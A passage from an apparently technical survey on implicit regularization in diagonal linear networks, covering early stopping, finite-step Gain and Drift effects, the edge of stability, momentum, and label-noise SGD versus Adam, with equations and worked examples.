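Reducing $\alpha$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ only doubles the initial wait, but Nishiyama and Imaizumi find that small $\alpha$ also slows the end of training. Without a penalty and with more features than examples, the loss finally decays like $e^{-2\gamma t}$, and $\gamma$ gets smaller as $\alpha$ does. This is plausible because any error that the active features cannot remove must be fitted by coordinates near zero, which move very slowly under the preconditioner. The trade-off between accuracy and time that Woodworth and colleagues described for the start of training therefore continues to the end.

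With large $\alpha$ and a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$, the order reverses. The network quickly fits the training data with a dense solution that predicts badly, then moves abruptly to a sparse one much later, at a time proportional to $\log(\alpha)/\lambda$. This delayed transition has been linked to grokking, in which a neural network's test performance improves suddenly long after it has fitted the training set.

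Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove the mean-field equations over any fixed training time for a network that cuts off very large weights, but they derive the phases and the final rate by non-rigorous arguments. Simulations with 500 features, a tenth of them relevant, agreed closely with the predictions. On gene expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the final test errors also agreed with the predictions but the convergence rates did not, though they still fell as $\alpha$ shrank.

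### Stopping before the noise switches on

Now let $y = X\beta^\ast + \xi$, where the entries of $\xi$ are independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An interpolator has to fit $\xi$, and the error of the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator falls only like $1/\log(d/n)$. Early stopping can reduce this error, because noise coordinates usually have smaller gradients than signal coordinates and so start growing later.

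If we average the loss over the examples and ignore interference between features, the initial gradient is about $|\beta^\ast_i|$ for a relevant coordinate and $|(X^\top\xi)_i|/n$ for an irrelevant one. The largest of the irrelevant gradients is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$, which is 0.2 for $n = 500$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$. Coefficients of size 1 switch on near $\tau = 1$ and the first noise coordinate near $\tau = 5$, so a run that stops between those times fits the signal and almost none of the noise.

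Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019), in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, made this rigorous for gradient descent on the two-layer network. With small enough $\alpha$, a suitable step size and the right stopping time, they prove that

$$\|\beta - \beta^\ast\|_2^2 \lesssim \frac{r\,\sigma^2\log d}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - 1/(8d^3)$. Unless $r$ is nearly as large as $d$, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant in the worst case. At the stopping time, every coefficient outside the support is at most of order $\sqrt\alpha$.

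The main difficulty in the proof is interference: early in training, an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a large unlearned signal can grow faster than a small relevant one. Vaškevičius and colleagues assume the restricted isometry property with a constant of order $1/\sqrt r$, up to a logarithm, so that the network learns the large signals and removes their interference before irrelevant features grow too large. For random data, this assumption requires on the order of $r^2\log(d/r)$ examples, while the Lasso needs only about $r\log(d/r)$. In their simulations, a number of examples linear in $r$ was enough, and the method also worked on features with correlation 0.5, which violate the assumption, so the stricter requirement is probably needed only for the proof.

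If the smallest true coefficient is more than about twice the largest noise gradient, the $\log d$ in the bound becomes $\log r$, so irrelevant features no longer add to the error. The Lasso does not improve in the same way, because a penalty large enough to exclude the noise also shrinks every relevant coefficient. In simulations of this regime, early-stopped training matched least squares on the true support, but the Lasso did not.

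Small coefficients take a long time to learn at a fixed step size. Vaškevičius and colleagues therefore add a diagonal preconditioner that repeatedly doubles the step size of coordinates that are still small. This reduces the number of steps from order $\kappa\log(1/\alpha)$ to order $\log\kappa\,\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest coefficient that stands out from the noise. The doubling can start only after the interference has become small, and the run would diverge if it were never stopped.

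### Depth and the stopping window

Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021) proved the same error rate for networks of depth $L > 2$ in *Implicit Sparse Regularization*. They assume that no two columns of $X$ have a correlation above order $1/(r\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero true coefficient. A user can check this condition directly, whereas checking restricted isometry is NP-hard. For random data, however, the condition needs on the order of $r^2\kappa^2$ examples to hold.

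They also proved that, for fixed $\alpha$ and step size, their lower bound on the number of iterations in the stopping window increases with depth. Some of this increase only reflects slower training, which lengthens the window as well as the time coefficients take to grow. A coefficient starts at $\alpha^L$, which for their $\alpha = 0.005$ is $2.5\times10^{-5}$ with two layers and $6\times10^{-10}$ with four. If the gradient is treated as constant, a coefficient takes about 25 times as long to reach 1 with three layers as with two, and about 1,900 times as long with four.

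Depth also brings a real gain because coefficients grow more abruptly in deeper networks. Li and colleagues require irrelevant coefficients to stay below $\alpha^{L/4}$. Under the same approximation, a noise coordinate in a two-layer network crosses this threshold after 75 per cent of the time it takes to become large, compared with about 99 per cent in a three-layer network. When experiments used a starting coefficient of $10^{-5}$ at every depth, deeper networks still had a wider early-stopping window. At a starting coefficient of $0.002$, deeper networks recovered the target but the two-layer network did not.

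The theorem requires a step size proportional to $\alpha^L$, far below the 0.01 used in the window experiments, so it does not cover those runs.

### Does early stopping avoid tuning?

The right stopping time depends on the noise level and the smallest coefficient worth finding, neither of which the user knows. The best Lasso penalty $\lambda$ depends on the noise in the same way. Vaškevičius and colleagues note that step size times iterations, divided by $\log(1/\alpha)$, corresponds to $1/\lambda$, and that its best value is of order $\sqrt n/(\sigma\sqrt{\log d})$, the inverse of the best Lasso penalty. Berthier's theorem gives the same correspondence for the averaged path. Early stopping therefore replaces the Lasso penalty with the stopping time as a tuning parameter, and adds two more, $\alpha$ and the step size. The step size must be below a constant divided by the largest true coefficient,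 which one trial gradient step can estimate to within a factor of two.

Early stopping saves computation because a single run passes through all the candidate models, one per gradient step, while the Lasso needs a new optimisation for each penalty. Choosing among the candidates still requires held-out data. In simulations, Vaškevičius and colleagues saved 200 models from each run and picked one with a validation set a quarter the size of the training set. For the Lasso, they tried 200 penalties and picked the best one using the true coefficients, but early stopping still had lower error when the signal was strong. They did not compare it with a Lasso followed by a least-squares refit on the selected features, which would remove the shrinkage and probably much of the gap.

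## Learning rate, mini-batches and momentum in a diagonal network

Gradient flow on a diagonal network keeps $u\odot v$ at $\alpha^2$, and this value determines the potential that selects the end point. A finite learning rate, mini-batches and momentum all change the product during training, usually making it smaller, as if training had started from a smaller $\alpha$. But the product can shrink more in some coordinates than in others, which can move the run away from the sparse solution.

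### One step of gradient descent

Most papers on finite steps write the two-layer network as a single product, $\beta = a\odot b$, with $a$ starting at $2\alpha$ and $b$ at zero. This is the standard network with $u = (a+b)/2$ and $v = (a-b)/2$, and the conserved quantity becomes the balance $a^2 - b^2 = 4\,u\odot v$. In this section the loss is averaged over the $n$ examples, and $\eta$ is the step size on $a$ and $b$, which corresponds to $\eta/2$ on $u$ and $v$. With $z = \eta g$, one step of gradient descent is

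$$a' = a - z\odot b, \qquad b' = b - z\odot a.$$

Squaring and subtracting cancels the cross terms and leaves

$$a'^2 - b'^2 = (1 - z^2)\odot(a^2 - b^2).$$

In terms of the standard weights, the step multiplies $u$ by $1-z$ and $v$ by $1+z$.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, call the accumulated shrinkage the Gain:

$$\mathrm{Gain}_i = -\sum_k \log\big|1 - z_{k,i}^2\big|, \qquad \alpha_{\infty,i} = \alpha\,e^{-\mathrm{Gain}_i/2}.$$

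Here $\alpha_{\infty,i}$ is the effective initialisation of coordinate $i$. A step with $z = 0.5$ adds 0.29 to the Gain and multiplies $\alpha_{\infty,i}$ by 0.87, while a step with $z = 0.9$ adds 1.66 and multiplies it by 0.44. For small steps the Gain is about $z^2$. The Gain does not depend on the sign of the gradient.

When $\alpha$ is small, the hyperbolic entropy with these new scales is, to leading order,

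$$4R_{\alpha_\infty}(\beta) \approx \sum_i\Big(2\log\frac1\alpha + \mathrm{Gain}_i\Big)|\beta_i|.$$

The Gain therefore acts as an extra penalty on each unit of a coefficient. If it is equal in all coordinates, the run behaves as if it had started from a smaller $\alpha$ and ends closer to the minimum-$\ell_1$ solution. If it is larger on the coordinates that are nonzero in the sparse solution, the learned solution is biased towards other coordinates.

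### Mini-batch noise

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* derived an effective initialisation earlier, from a continuous model of SGD with one example per step. The model adds noise to gradient flow, with a variance proportional to the current loss, so the noise disappears as the network fits the data. If $h_i$ is the mean square of feature $i$, the noisy flow ends at the minimiser of the hyperbolic entropy with

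$$\alpha_{\infty,i} = \alpha\exp\Big(-\eta\,h_i\int_0^\infty L(\beta(t))\,dt\Big).$$

The Gain gives the same formula for small steps. In coordinate $i$, the gradient on one example is the residual times the feature. If the residual and feature are unrelated, the gradient's mean square is about $2h_iL$. Summing $\eta^2 h_iL$, half the mean squared step, over steps of length $\eta$ gives the exponent.

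The loss integral is larger when the loss falls slowly, so slow training strengthens the bias towards sparsity. In a test with 40 examples, 100 features and 5 non-zero coefficients, SGD from $\alpha = 0.05$ generalised better than gradient descent. Of two SGD runs from $\alpha = 0.1$, the one with the larger loss integral had the lower validation loss. The paper proves that the noisy flow converges with high probability if the step size is below an explicit bound. This proof covers the continuous model, and there is no guarantee that the result holds for SGD in practice.

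Even and colleagues removed the approximation. Their characterisation holds for mini-batch SGD with any batch size and any sequence of step sizes, provided the run converges to an interpolator. They also prove that SGD converges when the step size is below a constant divided by the product of the largest curvature of a mini-batch loss and a bound on the size of the coefficients. The expected loss then falls exponentially, at a guaranteed rate proportional to $\eta\alpha^2$.

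### Why large steps help SGD and can harm full-batch descent

Even and colleagues generated 20 examples with 30 independent standard Gaussian features and noiseless targets from 3 non-zero coefficients. They trained the network from $\alpha \approx 0.07$. With small steps, SGD and full-batch gradient descent both matched gradient flow. As the step size grew, the test loss of SGD fell and that of full-batch descent rose. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverged.

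The first step already shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the three coefficients are equal and their squares sum to 1. At $\beta = 0$, the full-batch gradient is, up to sign, the average of $x_i\langle x,\beta^\ast\rangle$ over 20 examples. Its mean square is 0.40 on a relevant coordinate, eight times the 0.05 on an irrelevant one. For a single example, the mean squares are 1.67 and 1, because there is no averaging to reduce the noise from products of $x_i$ with other features.

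Since the Gain is roughly a sum of squared gradients, SGD raises the penalty on all coordinates by similar amounts, while full-batch descent raises it mostly on the support. Even and colleagues saw this pattern in 100 runs with 50 examples, 100 features and 4 non-zero coefficients. They could not analyse the sum of squared gradients over a whole run, and relied on the observation that the first few steps largely determine how the Gain is distributed.

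For Gaussian features of unit variance and batches of size $b$, they also estimate the total Gain in the range of step sizes where they can prove convergence. It is of order

$$\frac{\eta\,d}{b}\,\log\frac1\alpha\,\|\beta^\ast\|_1.$$

Halving the batch size therefore has about the same effect on the total as doubling the step size. Full-batch descent accumulates a total $n$ times smaller than single-example SGD at the same step size, but accumulates it on the wrong coordinates.

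### Drift

The theorem of Even and colleagues contains another correction, a shift of the reference point away from zero. They neglected it because it is at most about $\alpha^2$ in size. In October 2026, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz showed in *Mind the Drift* that this shift can determine which solution a run reaches.

Multiplying the steps together gives $\log|u/v| = -2\sum_k z_k - D$, where the Drift $D$ is

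$$D = \sum_k d(z_k), \qquad d(z) = \log\left|\frac{1+z}{1-z}\right| - 2z.$$

Since $\beta = u\odot u - v\odot v$ and $|u_iv_i| = \alpha_{\infty,i}^2$, the end point satisfies

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\Big(\frac{\beta}{2\alpha_\infty^2}\Big) + D = -2\sum_k z_k.$$

The right-hand side lies in the row space of $X$, even with mini-batches. The equation is therefore the optimality condition for

$$\min_{X\beta = y}\ R_{\alpha_\infty}(\beta) + \tfrac14\langle D, \beta\rangle.$$

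This is the Gain–Drift objective of Sanyal and colleagues, written with the constants used here. It describes the end point only if the run converges and both sums are finite.

The Gain increases the penalty on a coefficient whatever its sign, whereas the Drift favours one sign over the other. A coefficient that grows in the positive direction has a negative gradient, so its Drift is negative and reduces its penalty. At $z = -0.5$ the Drift is $-0.10$ and the Gain is 0.29, and at $z = -0.9$ they are $-1.14$ and 1.66. For small steps the Drift is about $\tfrac23z^3$.

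For a growing positive coefficient with $x = -z > 0$, the two add up to

$$2\big(x - \log(1+x)\big)$$

per step. This is always positive, so finite steps do make growing coefficients more expensive, but by much less than the Gain alone suggests. If we treat the gradient as constant until the coefficient is large, the total comes to a fraction $x/\log(1+x) - 1$ of the original price $2\log(1/\alpha)$. That is 23 per cent for $x = 0.5$ and 40 per cent for $x = 0.9$, whatever $\alpha$ is. Starting from smaller weights does not remove the effect, because the coefficient then needs more steps to grow.

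### Two equations and three unknowns

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the competition with

$$\sqrt2\,\beta_1 + \beta_3 = B, \qquad \sqrt2\,\beta_2 + \beta_3 = B.$$

The sparse solution $(0, 0, B)$ has $\ell_1$ norm $B$, and the dense solution $(B/\sqrt2, B/\sqrt2, 0)$ has $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt2B$. By symmetry, the first two coefficients stay equal during training and both equations have the same residual $r$. The gradient is $r$ on the third coordinate and $r/\sqrt2$ on the other two, so the third coordinate, the only nonzero one in the sparse solution, takes the largest steps.

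The comparison uses $B = 3.1$ and step sizes of 0.3 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.3, a run from $\alpha = 0.028$ accumulates the following amounts.

| | Coordinates 1 and 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3.07 | 9.96 |
| Drift | −1.34 | −6.84 |
| Sum | 1.73 | 3.12 |

Before these corrections, the sparse solution has a lower penalty than the dense one by $(\sqrt2 - 1)\cdot2\log(1/\alpha) \approx 2.95$ per unit of $B$. The Gain adds 9.96 to the sparse solution's penalty and only $\sqrt2\times3.07 = 4.34$ to the dense solution's, which more than cancels this advantage. The Drift then shifts the difference back in the sparse solution's favor by 4.94.

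The run ends with a third coefficient of 2.55, close to the 2.74 that gradient flow reaches from the same start. Minimising the objective with the Gain but without the Drift would give 0.19, an almost completely dense solution. The shift that Even and colleagues neglected is only about 0.00004 in the third coordinate, but it matters because the hyperbolic entropy is extremely steep near zero when the effective $\alpha$ is small.

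Sanyal and colleagues prove that in this example, while $\eta|r| < 1$ and $r$ stays negative, the Gain favours the dense solution and the Drift favours the sparse one. When $\eta|r|$ is between $\sqrt2$ and 2, both effects reverse. They reverse because the Gain and the Drift each become infinite at $|z| = 1$, where a step sets one of the weights to exactly zero. For a growing coefficient, their sum stays finite there. While $r$ stays negative, the sum tilts this example slightly towards the dense solution, so the Drift can offset most of the Gain but not all.

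They also bound the distance to a sparse target $\beta^\ast$ with support $S$. Suppose every $h$ with $Xh = 0$ has an $\ell_1$ norm on $S$ of at most $c$ times its $\ell_1$ norm off $S$. Then

$$\|\beta_\infty - \beta^\ast\|_1 \le (1+c)\,A\,\sinh\Big(c\,\rho + \max_{i\notin S}|D_i|\Big),$$

where $A = \sum_{i\notin S}2\alpha_{\infty,i}^2$ and $\rho$ is the largest value of $|\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta^\ast_i/2\alpha_{\infty,i}^2) + D_i|$ on the support. In the run above the bound is 1.51 and the actual distance is 1.32. The bound needs the whole trajectory as input, so it explains a finished run and cannot predict one.

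### The edge of stability

Near an interpolator, the loss is nearly quadratic in the weights. In a direction of curvature $s$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta s$, so the distance grows if $s > 2/\eta$. The largest curvature is called the sharpness. In many networks it rises during training to about $2/\eta$, and the loss then oscillates for a long time without diverging, a regime called the edge of stability.

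Before the edge, gradients tend to keep their signs, and both the Gain and the Drift accumulate. At the edge, each step overshoots and the next gradient nearly reverses sign. Two steps with $z = 0.5$ and $z = -0.5$ together add 0.58 to the Gain, but their Drifts cancel. Sanyal and colleagues prove both statements under assumptions on the signs of the gradients. The Drift can compensate less for the Gain the longer a run oscillates.

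Even and colleagues describe the same process for full-batch descent from small weights. The run first follows gradient flow towards the sparse solution. If that solution is too sharp for the step size, the run starts to oscillate, but only on the support, because the other weights are close to zero. The Gain therefore grows there, the support coefficients shrink, and the run moves towards a flatter, denser interpolator. With SGD at the largest usable step sizes, all coordinates fluctuate about equally.

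In the example with two equations, the sharpness at an interpolator is at least the largest eigenvalue of $\tfrac2nX\,\mathrm{diag}(|\beta|)X^\top$. This lower bound is $2B = 6.2$ at the sparse solution and $\sqrt2B = 4.4$ at the dense one. With a step size of 0.3, the run can settle where the sharpness is at most 6.7, so it can still reach the sparse solution. With a step size of 0.4, the limit falls to 5 and, barring coincidences, the run cannot settle at an interpolator whose third coefficient is above 1.05. In the experiment of Sanyal and colleagues, the run with step size 0.4 oscillated and ended at a denser solution than the run with 0.3.

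Flatter solutions are not always denser. If $\bar x_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ over the examples, the sharpness is at least $2\sum_i\bar x_i^2|\beta_i|$. A run can therefore settle only where

$$\sum_i\bar x_i^2\,|\beta_i| \le \frac1\eta.$$

This is a bound on a weighted $\ell_1$ norm. If all features have the same non-zero mean, a large step size limits the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm, even when $\alpha$ is large. In the example, the third feature has mean 1 and the others have mean 0.71, so the bound disfavors the sparse solution. If the features have mean zero, the bound imposes no constraint. Nacson and colleagues (2022) used features with non-zero means in their sparse regression problems, while Even and colleagues used features with mean zero. Large steps can therefore have opposite effects in the two settings.

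### Controlling the Gain

Sanyal and colleagues changed gradient descent so that the Gain falls on coordinates with small gradients. Their update is

$$a' = \frac{(1+z^2)\odot a - z\odot b}{\sqrt M}, \qquad b' = \frac{(1+z^2)\odot b - z\odot a}{\sqrt M},$$

with $M = \max_j(1 + z_j^2 + z_j^4)$. One step adds $\log M - \log(1+z_i^2+z_i^4)$ to the Gain of coordinate $i$. If the largest $|z|$ is 0.9, that coordinate gets nothing and a coordinate with zero gradient gets 0.90. Ordinary gradient descent would give them 1.66 and nothing.

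They tested the method on noiseless data with 48 examples, 768 features and 4 non-zero coefficients, starting from $\alpha \approx 0.02$. All methods used a step size of 0.35 for the first 500 epochs and 0.05 for the remaining 9,500, and all reached the edge of stability. Gain control ended much closer to the target than full-batch descent or SGD with batches of 12. The ranking was the same with a smoothly decreasing step size and with a constant step size of 0.1, though Gain control converged more slowly with the constant step size. SGD's poor result shows that an even Gain in expectation does not guarantee accurate recovery.

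In the same setting, gradient flow would select a sparser solution than the one full-batch descent found. The large steps had therefore made the solution less sparse, and the comparisons do not establish that Gain control improves on using small steps. Sanyal and colleagues prove that Gain control converges for sufficiently small constant steps, but they assume convergence when they describe its end point at larger steps.

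### Deeper networks

Also in October 2026, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended the analysis to $\beta = u^L - v^L$ for any depth $L \ge 2$. They keep the potential of gradient flow fixed and treat the difference between gradient descent and mirror descent as a perturbation of the starting weights. For $L > 2$, a positive coefficient's starting value enters the potential through $u_0^{2-L}$, and finite steps replace this by $u_0^{2-L} + \delta$. They prove that

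$$\|\delta\|_2 \le C\,\max_t\eta_t,$$

where $C$ depends on the data, the depth and the start. Each step causes an error of order $\eta^2$, and the number of steps needed grows like $1/\eta$, so the total is linear in $\eta$. Earlier estimates for deep networks had either required exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove convergence instead of assuming it, for step sizes below an explicit bound. For SGD, they prove almost sure convergence in the model with non-negative coefficients, $\beta = u^L$. They also connect the end point to weighted $\ell_1$ minimisation. If the perturbation changes every weight by at most half, and $X$ satisfies a stronger form of the null space property, then weighted and ordinary $\ell_1$ minimisation recover the same sparse target. Under this condition on $X$, moderate steps can therefore make the weights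 uneven without changing the solution. Like Even and colleagues, they find that the perturbation does not itself promote sparsity, since it is largest on the coordinates that move most.

The experiments used 20 examples, 100 features and 3 non-zero coefficients, with all coefficients starting at $10^{-5}$. The perturbation grew linearly with the step size, as predicted, and runs converged even at step sizes larger than the theorem allows.

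Before any oscillation starts, small weights make the relative effect of step size much smaller in deeper networks than in two-layer ones. Each step introduces an error in $u^{2-L}$ proportional to $\eta^2g^2u^{L-2}$, which is tiny while the weight $u$ is still small. For three layers and a constant gradient, these errors add up to about $3\eta|g|\log(1/\alpha)$, compared with an initial value of $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta|g| = 0.1$ for steps on $u$, the accumulated gradient needed to grow the weight rises by about 1.4 per cent. In a two-layer network with the same step size on $u$, it rises by about 10 per cent, and a smaller $\alpha$ does not reduce this.

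### Momentum

Momentum adds to each step a fraction $m$ of the previous step. Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion (2024), in *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks*, approximate it by the equation

$$\lambda\,\ddot w + \dot w + \nabla F(w) = 0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta}{(1-m)^2},$$

where $w$ contains all the weights and $F$ is the loss as a function of them. Step size and momentum affect the path only through $\lambda$. For instance, $\eta = 0.01$ with $m = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.04$ with $m = 0.8$ both give $\lambda = 1$, so both should follow the same path, the second in half as many steps. The known error bounds for this approximation are far too loose to guarantee it, but experiments agreed with it even at fairly large step sizes.

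Unlike in plain linear regression, momentum affects the end point in the diagonal network, because it changes the balance $a^2 - b^2$. Papazov and colleagues show that for small $\lambda$ the final balance is approximately

$$|a_\infty^2 - b_\infty^2| \approx |a_0^2 - b_0^2|\odot\exp\Big(-\lambda\int_0^\infty g(t)^2\,dt\Big).$$

For small steps without momentum, the Gain gives the same expression with $\eta$ in place of $\lambda$. Therefore, a momentum of 0.9 shrinks the balance about as much as a step size 100 times as large would without momentum.

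They prove that the balance ends below its starting value in every coordinate if it never reaches zero, and that this holds for small enough $\lambda$. For the flow, they assume that the weights stay bounded and derive convergence from that. For momentum descent itself, with or without mini-batches, they assume convergence.

A smaller balance in every coordinate does not guarantee a sparser solution, because the shrinkage can be uneven, as it is for full-batch descent. Papazov and colleagues set this problem aside after checking that the overall size of the balance explained their results. That explanation is plausible for their data, which had 20 examples, 30 features with mean 1 and variance 1, and 5 equal non-zero coefficients. The common mean adds the same amount to every coordinate of the first gradient, so the square of the expected gradient is only 1.44 times as large on the support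 as elsewhere. With centred features, they saw no clear effect of momentum.

On the uncentred data, momentum gave a lower test loss than gradient flow over a range of $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ was above the range the theory covers, because the balance crossed zero during training. At still larger $\lambda$, the final balance grew again and the solutions became less sparse, so momentum, like the step size, has to be tuned to the data.

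## SGD and Adam with noisy labels

Training with label noise adds a fresh random number to the target at every step. This keeps the weights moving after the network fits its training data, whereas mini-batch noise disappears at that point. Over a long time, the weights drift towards particular interpolators. In a diagonal network, the drift leads to sparse solutions whatever the scale of the initial weights. Adam's drift favours sparsity more strongly than SGD's if all features have the same scale.

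*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) demonstrates the difference on neural networks. The experiments started from weights that classified every training example correctly but did badly on test data. Mini-batch SGD cannot leave such a point. With label noise, SGD left both of the bad starting points tested, reaching the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from one and coming within 1% of it from the other.

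### Why the jitter lowers curvature

Let the target at each step be $y_i + \xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $f_i$ be the network's prediction on example $i$. At weights that fit the data, the gradient is $-\xi\,\nabla f_i$, and its covariance is $\sigma^2H$ with

$$H = \frac1n\sum_i \nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^\top.$$

This $H$ is also the Hessian of the loss there, the matrix of its second derivatives, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most and zero in directions that leave the fit unchanged.

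The weights that fit the data form the floor of a valley. Write $p$ for the position along the floor, $q$ for the displacement across it and $s(p)$ for the curvature, so that the loss is $\tfrac12 s(p)\,q^2$. One step multiplies $q$ by $1-\eta s$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2s$. These two effects balance when $q^2$ averages about $\eta\sigma^2/2$, whatever $s$ is. The slope along the valley is $\tfrac12s'(p)\,q^2$. It is zero on the floor itself, but the jitter keeps $q^2$ positive, so $p$ moves on average by

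$$-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4}\,s'(p)$$

per step, towards lower curvature. Nothing pushes back along the floor, so these tiny movements accumulate.

When there are many directions across the valley, the sum of their curvatures, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, replaces $s$. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) give this explanation in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* and credit the mechanism to Blanc and colleagues. They prove that, as $\eta\to0$, SGD with label noise moves along the valley in the direction that lowers $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. A noticeable change takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, or about a million steps at $\eta = 0.001$.

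### SGD and the weighted ℓ1 norm

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains the effect on a product of weights with a one-dimensional random walk. The walk starts at $w = 1$, and each step multiplies $w$ by $1+\eta$ or $1-\eta$ with equal probability. The mean of $w$ stays at 1, but an up step and a down step together multiply $w$ by $1-\eta^2$, so almost every run goes to zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, the median of $w$ after 1,000 steps is about 0.007.

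In the diagonal network the same arithmetic produces the Gain. With $h_j$ the mean square of feature $j$ and $\eta$ the step size on $a$ and $b$, as before, label noise adds about $\eta^2\sigma^2h_j$ to the Gain of coordinate $j$ at every step once the network fits the data. After $k$ steps, the penalty on each unit of $|\beta_j|$ is roughly

$$2\log\frac1\alpha + \eta^2\sigma^2h_j\,k.$$

The second term eventually dominates however large $\alpha$ was, and the run approaches the interpolator with the smallest $\sum_j h_j|\beta_j|$.

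HaoChen and colleagues proved recovery for the non-negative model $\beta = w\odot w$ with Gaussian features and $r$ true coefficients equal to 1. On the order of $r^2$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, even when the starting weights are arbitrarily large. The proof requires very strong noise and a learning rate that falls twice during training.

Gaussian noise of equal size on every weight does not lead gradient descent to the sparse solution. With $n \le d/3$ and a true $\beta$ of zero, gradient descent with this noise provably never settles into a stationary distribution. The zero solution is the flattest, but there are so many dense interpolators with only slightly higher curvature that the weights drift among those instead. Gaussian noise also helped less than label noise in an experiment with VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 images. Adding label noise to large-batch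 training improved validation error by about 15% and matched small-batch training, while the best Gaussian noise improved it by about 2%.

Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analysed the same non-negative model in continuous time, without requiring extreme noise. By their calculation, $\log\beta$ follows a noisy mirror flow on

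$$\frac1n\|X\beta-y\|_2^2 + \delta\sum_j h_j\beta_j,$$

where $\delta$ is proportional to the step size times the noise variance. This is a Lasso with weights $h_j$, so at a finite step size the solution also shrinks slightly. For Gaussian features, they distinguish two cases:

- If $\delta$ is below about twice the smallest true coefficient, coefficients outside the support decay exponentially to zero, and the others fluctuate around the Lasso solution by about $\sqrt\delta$.
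- If $\delta$ is above about twice the largest true coefficient, every coefficient goes to zero.

In an experiment with 40 examples, 100 features and 4 non-zero coefficients, both gradient descent and SGD recovered the target to within about 0.002 with label noise, but neither recovered it without label noise.

In the limit of small steps, Li, Wang and Arora reduced the required number of examples from order $r^2$ to order $r\log d$ for any initialization scale. They also proved that the slow movement reaches the global minimum of SGD's criterion in the diagonal network.

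### Adam's criterion

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, carried the analysis over to Adam. On the valley floor, the mean squared gradient of weight $j$ is $\sigma^2H_{jj}$. Adam divides by its root, so with $\varepsilon = 0$ the factor on that weight settles at $1/(\sigma\sqrt{H_{jj}})$. The factors also rescale the jitter, and the slow movement then follows the negative of

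$$\sum_j\frac{\nabla H_{jj}}{\sqrt{H_{jj}}} = 2\,\nabla\sum_j\sqrt{H_{jj}}.$$

Adam therefore lowers $\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2})$, the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of $H$, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries. The momentum parameter $\rho_1$ does not appear in the result because, near the minimizers, the averaged gradient nearly equals the current one in expectation.

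The square root in the criterion comes from the square root in Adam's denominator. Li, Wen and Lyu define a family called AdamE, which divides by the averaged squared gradient raised to a power $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ is Adam and $\lambda = 0$ is SGD with momentum. The same calculation gives the criterion $\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1-\lambda})$ for this family. If the weights in each group $B$ share one scaling factor, the criterion is the sum over groups of $\sqrt{|B|\,\mathrm{tr}(H_B)}$, where $H_B$ is the part of $H$ belonging to the group. With a single group, as in AdaSGD, this has the same minimisers as SGD's criterion, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. The difference between Adam and SGD therefore comes from scaling weights separately, not from adapting the overall step size.

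### From curvature to norms

For the diagonal network, $f_i = \sum_j x_{ij}(u_j^2 - v_j^2)$, so the derivatives of $f_i$ are $2x_{ij}u_j$ and $-2x_{ij}v_j$. Averaging their squares over the examples gives diagonal entries $4h_ju_j^2$ and $4h_jv_j^2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = 4\sum_jh_j(u_j^2+v_j^2), \qquad \mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2}\big) = 2\sum_j\sqrt{h_j}\,\big(|u_j|+|v_j|\big).$$

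Many pairs $(u_j, v_j)$ give the same coefficient $\beta_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$. If both weights are non-zero, shrinking both squares by the same amount preserves $\beta_j$ and lowers both sums. At a minimum one of the two weights is therefore zero and the other has magnitude $\sqrt{|\beta_j|}$, which leaves

$$4\sum_jh_j|\beta_j| \quad\text{for SGD}, \qquad 2\sum_j\sqrt{h_j|\beta_j|} \quad\text{for Adam}.$$

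If all $h_j$ are equal, SGD's criterion is proportional to the $\ell_1$ norm, and Adam's is proportional to $\sum_j\sqrt{|\beta_j|}$. This sum has the same minimisers as its square, which is the $\ell_{0.5}$ quasi-norm (not a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality). A vector whose only nonzero entry is 1 and a vector with 100 entries of 0.01 both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, but their sums of square roots are 1 and 10.

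### The running example

The features in the equation $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ have unequal scales, with $h = (1, 4)$. For non-negative coefficients, SGD's criterion is proportional to $\beta_1 + 4\beta_2$ and Adam's to $\sqrt{\beta_1} + 2\sqrt{\beta_2}$.

| Interpolator | $\beta_1 + 4\beta_2$ | $\sqrt{\beta_1} + 2\sqrt{\beta_2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| $(2/3, 2/3)$ | 3.33 | 2.45 |
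| $(0, 1)$ | 4 | 2 |

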